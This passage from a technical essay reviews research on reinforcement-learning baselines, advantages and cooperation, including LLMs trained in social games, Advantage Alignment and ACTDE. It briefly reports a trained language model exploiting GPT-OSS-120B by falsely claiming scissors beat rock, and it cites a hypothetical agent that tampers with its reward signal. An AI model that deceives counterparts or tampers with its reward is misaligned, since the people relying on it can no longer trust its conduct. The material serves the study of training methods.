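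### Cooperation that arrives late

In another experiment, cooperation increased as returns rose. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), agents saw each candidate's most recent action and then chose whom to play a prisoner's dilemma with. A chosen agent couldn't refuse. The agents again used Q-learning, and their only rewards were the game's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

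At first, almost all the agents learned to defect. By about episode 2,500, they had learned to choose partners who had recently cooperated and to exploit them. From about episode 5,000, exploitation declined as more agents learned to defect against partners who had defected. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome around episode 10,000, and by episode 15,000 most agents were playing something close to tit-for-tat. Total rewards were highest in this last phase. When the researchers paired agents at random, the agents quickly learned to defect and kept defecting.

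Partner selection changes the action value of cooperating. If every partner cooperates, an agent earns 4 per game by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so cooperating is worthwhile once it brings at least a third more games. Early on, agents chose partners almost at random, so cooperating brought no extra games. Later, agents with good records attracted partners, and more and more agents punished defection.

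Agents that explored more, by trying random acts more often, passed through the phases faster but cooperated less at the end. Those that explored too little didn't reach a cooperative outcome even with twice as many episodes. Rewards and cooperation rose together in the successful runs, so an improving agent doesn't have to become less cooperative. The experiment can't show how a baseline would affect this, because Q-learning doesn't use one.

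### Language models learn to take everything

The closest evidence for modern training comes from Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained language models to play three games of ten rounds each, usually against copies of themselves:

- **The iterated prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers called the choices A and B, so that the models couldn't simply recognise the game.
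- **Split No-Comm.** Two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players know all the values.
- **Trust-and-Split.** Two players divide 10 coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one of them and 1 to the other. Each player sees only its own rock-paper-scissors hand, and the winning hand gets the higher value, so the players must exchange messages to find out who values the coins more.

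The main training method was a multi-agent form of GRPO in which each agent maximises its own reward. The baseline is the average return of other games that began with the same random events, such as the same hands. The method doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up playing greedily. In the prisoner's dilemma, their average rewards started above what mutual defection earns and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy players do and then fell back, while Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models honestly told each other their hands and then both asked for all the coins.

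In Trust-and-Split, a very small incentive can produce this result. If the requests add up to more than 10 coins, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests. Two cooperative players give all the coins to whoever values them more, which earns 100 points for one and 0 for the other, an average of 50. Two greedy players get 5 coins each, worth 50 and 5 points, an average of 27.5. The player who values the coins less gains only 5 points by asking for all of them instead of none, but a cooperative partner then loses 50.

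Greed therefore earns a player an average of 2.5 more per round than cooperation, whether its partner is cooperative or greedy. This difference is the same at every baseline. Unless the partner's later behaviour makes up for it, training favours greed over cooperation from the first update.

As in the one-shot calculation, the models' average reward fell as they became greedier, so the group baseline must have fallen too. The brief rise in the Qwen models' rewards looks more like the reversal described earlier. But once their rewards began to fall, so did the baseline, so a rising baseline can't explain the whole decline.

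### Rewarding both players together

Piche and colleagues also trained agents to maximise the sum of both players' rewards, using the same algorithm and the same kind of baseline. In Trust-and-Split, these agents earned 49.9 per round when paired with each other, out of a maximum of 50. The baseline must therefore have ended far higher than in the greedy runs, yet the agents still cooperated.

The difference comes from the rewards. When a player with the lower value asks for all the coins, it gains 5 but its partner loses 50, so the summed reward falls by 45. Greed now has a lower action value than cooperation, so policy improvement strengthens cooperation. This is good evidence that the ranking of acts under the reward matters more than how high the baseline is.

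Agents trained in this way are easy to exploit, however. The table gives average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split, including agents trained with a method called Advantage Alignment:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
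| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Advantage Alignment produced agents that mostly cooperated with each other and lost little to greedy opponents. These agents also took some advantage of partners that always cooperated.

### How Advantage Alignment teaches reciprocity

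Advantage Alignment adds a term to an agent's usual advantage. For agent 1 in round $t$, the update uses

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\,A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

where $A^1$ and $A^2$ are the two agents' advantages, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ now sets the strength of the extra term. The sum measures how well agent 1 has done in earlier rounds. If it has done well, the extra term reinforces acts that help agent 2. If it has done badly, the term reinforces acts that hurt agent 2.

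Suppose an act has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and +1 for agent 2, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. If agent 1's earlier advantages have a discounted sum of +2, the total is −0.5 + 1.8 = +1.3, so training reinforces the helpful act. If the sum is −2, the total is −0.5 − 1.8 = −2.3, so training discourages it.

The baseline matters more in Advantage Alignment than in ordinary policy gradients, because the extra term multiplies two advantages. In the example with a sum of +2, if agent 1's baseline was 1 too high in each of three earlier rounds, the discounted sum drops to about −0.44, and the total for the helpful act falls from +1.3 to about −0.9. This error doesn't cancel on average, because it multiplies agent 2's advantage, which depends on what agent 1 does. An inflated baseline could therefore discourage cooperation, although Piche and colleagues didn't test this directly.

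One of their comparisons fits the idea. When they stopped grouping games that shared the same hands, the average reward in Trust-and-Split fell from 41.3 to 27.0. They attribute the drop to noisier estimates, but without the grouping, an agent dealt good hands can also appear to have been treated well by its partner. Removing the grouping made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where the game itself involves no chance.

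Another comparison removed the reciprocal term but kept the part of the method that has agents sometimes play against older versions of themselves. All three runs became greedy in every game, and the average reward in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 2.96 to 1.0. The reciprocal term was therefore necessary for cooperation in these runs.

The main results average eight training runs per game, and the runs varied considerably. In each of the splitting games, two runs ended at the greedy level. If those two each earned 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six must have averaged about 46. The researchers found that in the poor runs, the probabilities used in training drifted from those used to generate the text, which led to bad updates and badly formatted replies. These failures therefore aren't clear examples of agents learning that greed earns more reward. The method also failed on another model,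 Olmo3 7B, where all three runs broke down after about 400 steps.

### The same learner with different partners

Piche and colleagues trained new agents against partners that didn't learn, to separate the learner from its partner. The new agents maximised only their own reward, using the same GRPO method that had produced greedy play. They learned to cooperate when their partners had already been trained with Advantage Alignment. These partners punished greed and returned to cooperation when the learner did, so cooperating earned more over the whole game.

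Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the learner instead began to exploit its partner after about 50 updates, and its own reward rose while the partner's fell. The learner sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, accepted this. The learner's algorithm and reward were the same in both experiments, which suggests that the partner's responses caused the difference.

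The experiment with GPT-OSS-120B also has the conditions for a genuine reversal, since the partner stayed the same and the learner's value rose. Suppose a fixed partner always cooperates in Trust-and-Split, and the learner makes three kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Coins requested with the higher value | Coins requested with the lower value | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 5 | 5 | 26.7 |
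| Cooperative | 10 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Greedy | 10 | 10 | 52.5 |

Cooperative requests are 23.3 points better than clumsy ones and 2.5 points worse than greedy ones, so their advantage stays positive until greedy requests are more than about nine times as common as clumsy ones. Training would therefore reinforce cooperation while the learner was still clumsy and discourage it later, with or without a baseline.

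The same process might explain why the Qwen models' reward rose briefly when both sides were still learning. Piche and colleagues' reward curves can't confirm this in either case, because they don't show how often the learner made each kind of request. A higher reward could come from more cooperative requests, better greedy ones or fewer clumsy ones.

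## Can the signal be changed so that acceptable acts are not later penalised?

To keep a learner making cooperative requests after it has discovered greedier ones, a developer has to change the average update, which also changes the policy that training leads to. Moving the baseline doesn't work, because a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled act has no effect on the average update.

### Comparing an act with its own predicted reward

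*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (Turner and Einhorn, 2023) proposes one such change to prevent mode collapse, in which a model puts nearly all its probability on one or a few outputs. Turner, who devised the method, objects that the advantage can reinforce one kind of event without limit, even if the alternative earns only slightly less. He also objects that it penalises acts that don't beat the policy's current average, which may keep the agent from finding better versions of them.

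In their example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. A party at one particular restaurant would earn 2, but if training penalises "party", the model may never produce that completion.

Their alternative is the action-conditioned TD error, or ACTDE. (TD stands for temporal difference, the gap between a prediction and a later, better-informed estimate.) It replaces the value in the usual formula with the critic's prediction for the act the agent took:

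$$A^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big] - Q(s,a)$$

In the wedding example there is no next situation, so the signal is the reward minus the reward predicted for that act. The table shows four samples. Both methods start with all predictions at zero and all acts equally likely. After each sample, they add the signal to the sampled act's logit and replace the relevant prediction with the reward just received.

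| Act sampled | Ordinary signal | Probability of "wedding" | ACTDE signal | Probability of "wedding" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding | 1 − 0 = +1 | 73% | 1 − 0 = +1 | 73% |
| Party | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 82% | 0.5 − 0 = +0.5 | 62% |
| Party | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 82% | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 62% |
| Wedding | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | 88% | 1 − 1 = 0 | 62% |

ACTDE makes no further changes after the second sample. The ordinary method raises the logit of "wedding" whenever it comes after "party", so the probability of "wedding" approaches one.

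If the critic closes only a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap each time, a sample changes the act's prediction by $\alpha(r-Q)$ and its logit by $r-Q$. The logit's total change is therefore always $1/\alpha$ times the prediction's. Once the predictions have risen from zero to the true rewards, the policy is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{r_a/\alpha}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. With rewards of 10 for pizza and 11 for cookies, a uniform start and $\alpha = 1$, the policy settles at 27% pizza and 73% cookies. Ordinary training would eventually choose cookies almost every time. The size of the rewards now matters as well as their order. With rewards of 100 and 110, pizza would end at about 0.005%.

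This formula is the exact solution from the earlier bandit example, stopped at time $1/\alpha$, so ACTDE resembles stopping training early. In that example, the acts earned 1, 0.6 and 0, and the policy initially chose the middle one 25% of the time. With $\alpha = 1$, the middle act ends at 35%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it ends at 8%. No sample lowered its logit, but the best act's logit rose further. So ACTDE keeps an inferior act from disappearing, but the act can still become rare.

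The protection is sometimes negligible. Turner and Einhorn consider an agent that can eat pizza for a reward of 10 or tamper with its reward signal for a reward of 100, and that starts by tampering 99% of the time. They put the final probability of eating pizza at about 0.02%, but by their own rule it would be less than one in $10^{41}$.

### A small Transformer playing against itself

Einhorn tested the method on a three-layer Transformer with two tokens, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The model played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting after cooperating earned a reward of 2, cooperating twice in a row earned 0.5, defecting twice in a row earned −0.74, and cooperating after defecting earned −1.76. The best strategy was to alternate between cooperating and defecting.

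PPO quickly learned to alternate every time. With ACTDE, the model drifted towards a mixture of strategies. Its probability of alternating, averaged over ten trials, first rose above 90% and then fell to about 70% after 10,000 rounds of training.

Turner and Einhorn could not tell whether the policy was converging on the mixture their formula predicts or on choosing every strategy equally often. A trial with different payoffs made them lean towards the second. Converging on a uniform policy would be a serious weakness, since such a policy ignores the reward. The results also depended on details such as whether the program rescaled the advantages. Einhorn tried to compare the methods on language models playing a text adventure, but the models never learned the game.

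### Is advantage really to blame?

In the four-sample example, the ordinary baseline jumps between 1 and 0.5. One commenter on the post argued that this oscillation comes from the learning rate and the value estimate, and doesn't cause mode collapse. Turner replied that the oscillation did cause the collapse in the example, and that ACTDE converges even with a constant learning rate.

The arithmetic supports the commenter. If "wedding" has probability $p$, its exact advantage is $0.5(1-p)$, which is positive whenever $p$ is below one. The jumping baseline gives nearly the same signal on average, because "wedding" gets +0.5 when the previous sample was "party" and 0 when it was another "wedding". "Wedding" would therefore take over even with a steady baseline. Turner's wider complaint still stands, because he also directs it at policy gradients in general.

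Another objection was that the real problem is exploration. An agent can commit to the best act it has seen before trying enough others, and standard remedies, such as tracking how uncertain each estimate is, address this. The commenter argued that once the agent knows which act is best, it should nearly always choose it. Given a choice between ice cream and a slap in the face, for example, an agent using a softmax over rewards would keep choosing the slap some of the time, forever. Turner answered that he sees reward as a force that shapes how the network makes decisions, not as a statement of what is best. He also doubts that a network needs unlimited reinforcement to learn to reason correctly. His answer is most persuasive when the reward is only a rough guide to what people want.

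The argument is less persuasive for acts that nobody wants. Another commenter imagined a robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box correctly and −10 for potentially injuring a coworker. Under the formula, with a uniform start and $\alpha = 1$, the trained robot would still choose the dangerous act about once in 24,000 choices. Ordinary training would keep lowering that probability towards zero. A developer using ACTDE could reduce it to about once in 540 million by raising the penalty to 20, but would then have to set the size of every reward with its effect on the final probabilities in mind.

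A KL penalty gives the same final policy in this one-choice setting. With a weight of $\beta$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0(a)e^{r_a/\beta}$, so a weight of 1 also gives 27% and 73%. Developers usually use far smaller weights. At the 0.001 used in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, a reward gap of 0.4 would add 400 to the difference in logits, and the lower-reward act would have almost no probability.

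Because ACTDE's baseline depends on the act, it doesn't cancel out of the average update. When the predictions are accurate, every signal is zero and learning stops, even if the policy still often chooses a poor act. A commenter pointed out that an earlier method, Q-Prop, also used such a baseline but added a correction to preserve the original objective. ACTDE omits this correction by design.

Turner later added that, based on new evidence, he thought reinforcement learning from human feedback was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed. He still considered the theoretical analysis correct under its assumptions. Nobody seems to have published a test of ACTDE on a language model since.

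### Holding the baseline still

Holding the baseline constant would stop it rising. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Absolute to Relative* while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They replaced GRPO's group mean with a constant 0.5. They also tested a constant 1 in their own method, which adds a small bonus based on how each reply ranks within its group. Both changes significantly reduced accuracy and made training less stable, with accuracy declining late in training.

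Greater random drift may be part of the explanation. If a habit has no effect on a right-or-wrong reward, updates still push it at random, with a variance proportional to the average squared gap between reward and baseline. At a success rate of 99%, that average is about 0.01 if the baseline equals the value and 0.25 if it is fixed at 0.5. Leaving aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the habit would typically drift five times as far over many updates with the fixed baseline. A fixed baseline could therefore make incidental habits less stable late in training.

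The constant baselines in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* didn't cause this harm, but that experiment used each batch for only one update, and the theory predicts little difference in that case. Niu and colleagues didn't test whether reusing samples, clipping or noise explains their result.

*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets the baseline to the group mean or a minimum standard of correctness, whichever is higher, so the baseline is fixed only while the model is weak. In a group with rewards of −2, −2, −2 and −1, GRPO's baseline is −1.75, and the least bad reply scores above it. With a minimum of 0, that reply falls 1 below the baseline. Once the group mean passes the minimum, the baseline rises with it. Garg and colleagues allow this because a fixed baseline would put no pressure on the model to improve on merely acceptable answers.

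CoRPO therefore removes the early encouragement for failures but still penalises acceptable acts later. The first effect is weaker than it looks, because penalising a worse failure can make a better one more likely. Suppose 90% of replies earn −2, 10% earn −1, and the baseline is 0. Sampling the better failure lowers its logit by 0.9, but sampling the worse one raises the better one's logit by 0.2, so that logit still rises by 0.09 on average. Garg and colleagues nevertheless found that models trained with CoRPO to judge code were better at judging mathematics than those trained with GRPO, and that the same was true of models trained on mathematics and tested on code.

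### Ignoring negative advantages

Another approach is to learn only from acts that beat the baseline. In *ReLU to the Rescue*, Jesson, Lu and colleagues (2024) set every negative advantage to zero in an algorithm with a critic. They also limited how sharply the networks' outputs could change and added a form of random exploration. They prove, assuming non-negative rewards and other conditions, that the positive-only update maximises a lower bound on the value plus an extra term, so this change also alters the objective.

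On simulated robots, the full method beat PPO and three other algorithms on median performance, and restoring the negative advantages made it significantly worse. On 16 video games with new levels at test time, it did better than PPO on eight, about as well on five and worse on three. It did worse than PPO when the researchers ran 2,048 copies of the robot environment in parallel. They measured reward and didn't track whether the agent kept doing middling acts.

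Positive-only updates may make a model less cautious. Suppose a model under the ternary reward abstains half the time and gets 40% of its answers right. The value is −0.1, so abstaining has an advantage of +0.1 and attempting an answer averages −0.1. If training ignores negative advantages, wrong answers are not penalised. Each correct answer gets +1.1, so attempts average +0.44 while abstentions still get only +0.1, and training favours guessing. Jesson and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by using the expected return of each act, but that expectation can't be determined from the sampled reward for a single reply.

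In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, language models trained only on correct replies also gave steadily shorter replies, and one model, Qwen3-8B-Base, learned to guess answers directly instead of reasoning step by step. *EAPO* found shorter replies in open-ended question answering too, along with slow improvement in reward. Training only on correct replies may therefore discourage unrequested explanations. *EntroPIC* (2025) and the method in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) keep both correct and incorrect replies and adjust their relative weights to control entropy.

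A narrower version limits the penalty only for acts the developer has judged acceptable. Niu and colleagues needed this because their ranking bonus turns right-or-wrong rewards into graded ones, so a correct answer can score below its group's average. In a group of eight correct answers with eight different ranks, the last would get an advantage of about −1.6. They limit the penalty for any correct answer to 0.001, and report that this reduced the harm when the ranking bonus was large.

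### Changing what earns reward

The bandit with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 allows a direct comparison. At time 5, the policy chooses the acts 56%, 38% and 5% of the time. The table gives the average change in the middle act's logit from the next update, with the value as baseline unless stated otherwise:

| Change to training | Middle act's logit | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.074 | Nothing |
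| Fixed baseline | −0.074 | Stability, in some experiments |
| Positive advantages only | −0.044 | Direct penalties for bad acts |
| No penalty for sampling the middle act | −0.028 | Some pressure towards the best act |
| ACTDE with accurate predictions | 0 | Further improvement |
| Middle act's reward raised to 1 | +0.020 | Any preference for the best act over the middle one |

Ignoring the penalties slows the middle act's decline but doesn't stop it, because reinforcing the best act still lowers the middle act's logit. Only raising the middle act's reward makes training favour it at this point.

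Equal rewards still don't guarantee that the agent will keep doing both acts, because the ordinary softmax gradient favours the more common one. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) demonstrated this in a small simulation with three correct outputs. Even when all outputs began equally likely, GRPO ended up concentrating on one correct output at random. The paper's remedy adds a penalty for uneven probabilities among correct answers, which shifts reinforcement towards the rarer ones. The best policy under this objective gives every correct answer the same probability.

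The method was tested on three language models and five mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed competitive. On one competition, the chance of solving a problem within 64 attempts rose by up to 10 percentage points, and the equations in correct solutions became up to 45% more diverse. One drawback is that the ideal policy gives a clumsy correct solution as much probability as an elegant one. The method also protects only what the grader accepts, so if the grader marks "I don't know" as wrong, the ideal policy never abstains.

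A developer who wants to keep some preference for the best act could give the middle act a smaller bonus, but in the bandit the size is hard to get right. If the bonus is just under 0.4, the best act still eventually displaces the middle one, and if it is just over 0.4, the reverse happens. The developer could avoid guessing the number by setting a constraint that the middle act make up at least 30% of samples, with a multiplier that raises the bonus whenever the share is too low. The bonus would settle near 0.4, though it might swing above and below it first, as the multipliers in the safety experiments did. Average reward, excluding the bonus, would be 0.88 instead of 1.

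Behaviours that accompany an answer are easier to protect, because a bonus only has to outweigh any reduction in reward they cause. Sun and colleagues' reward for following users' preferences worked this way, but it needed a grader that could recognise those preferences.
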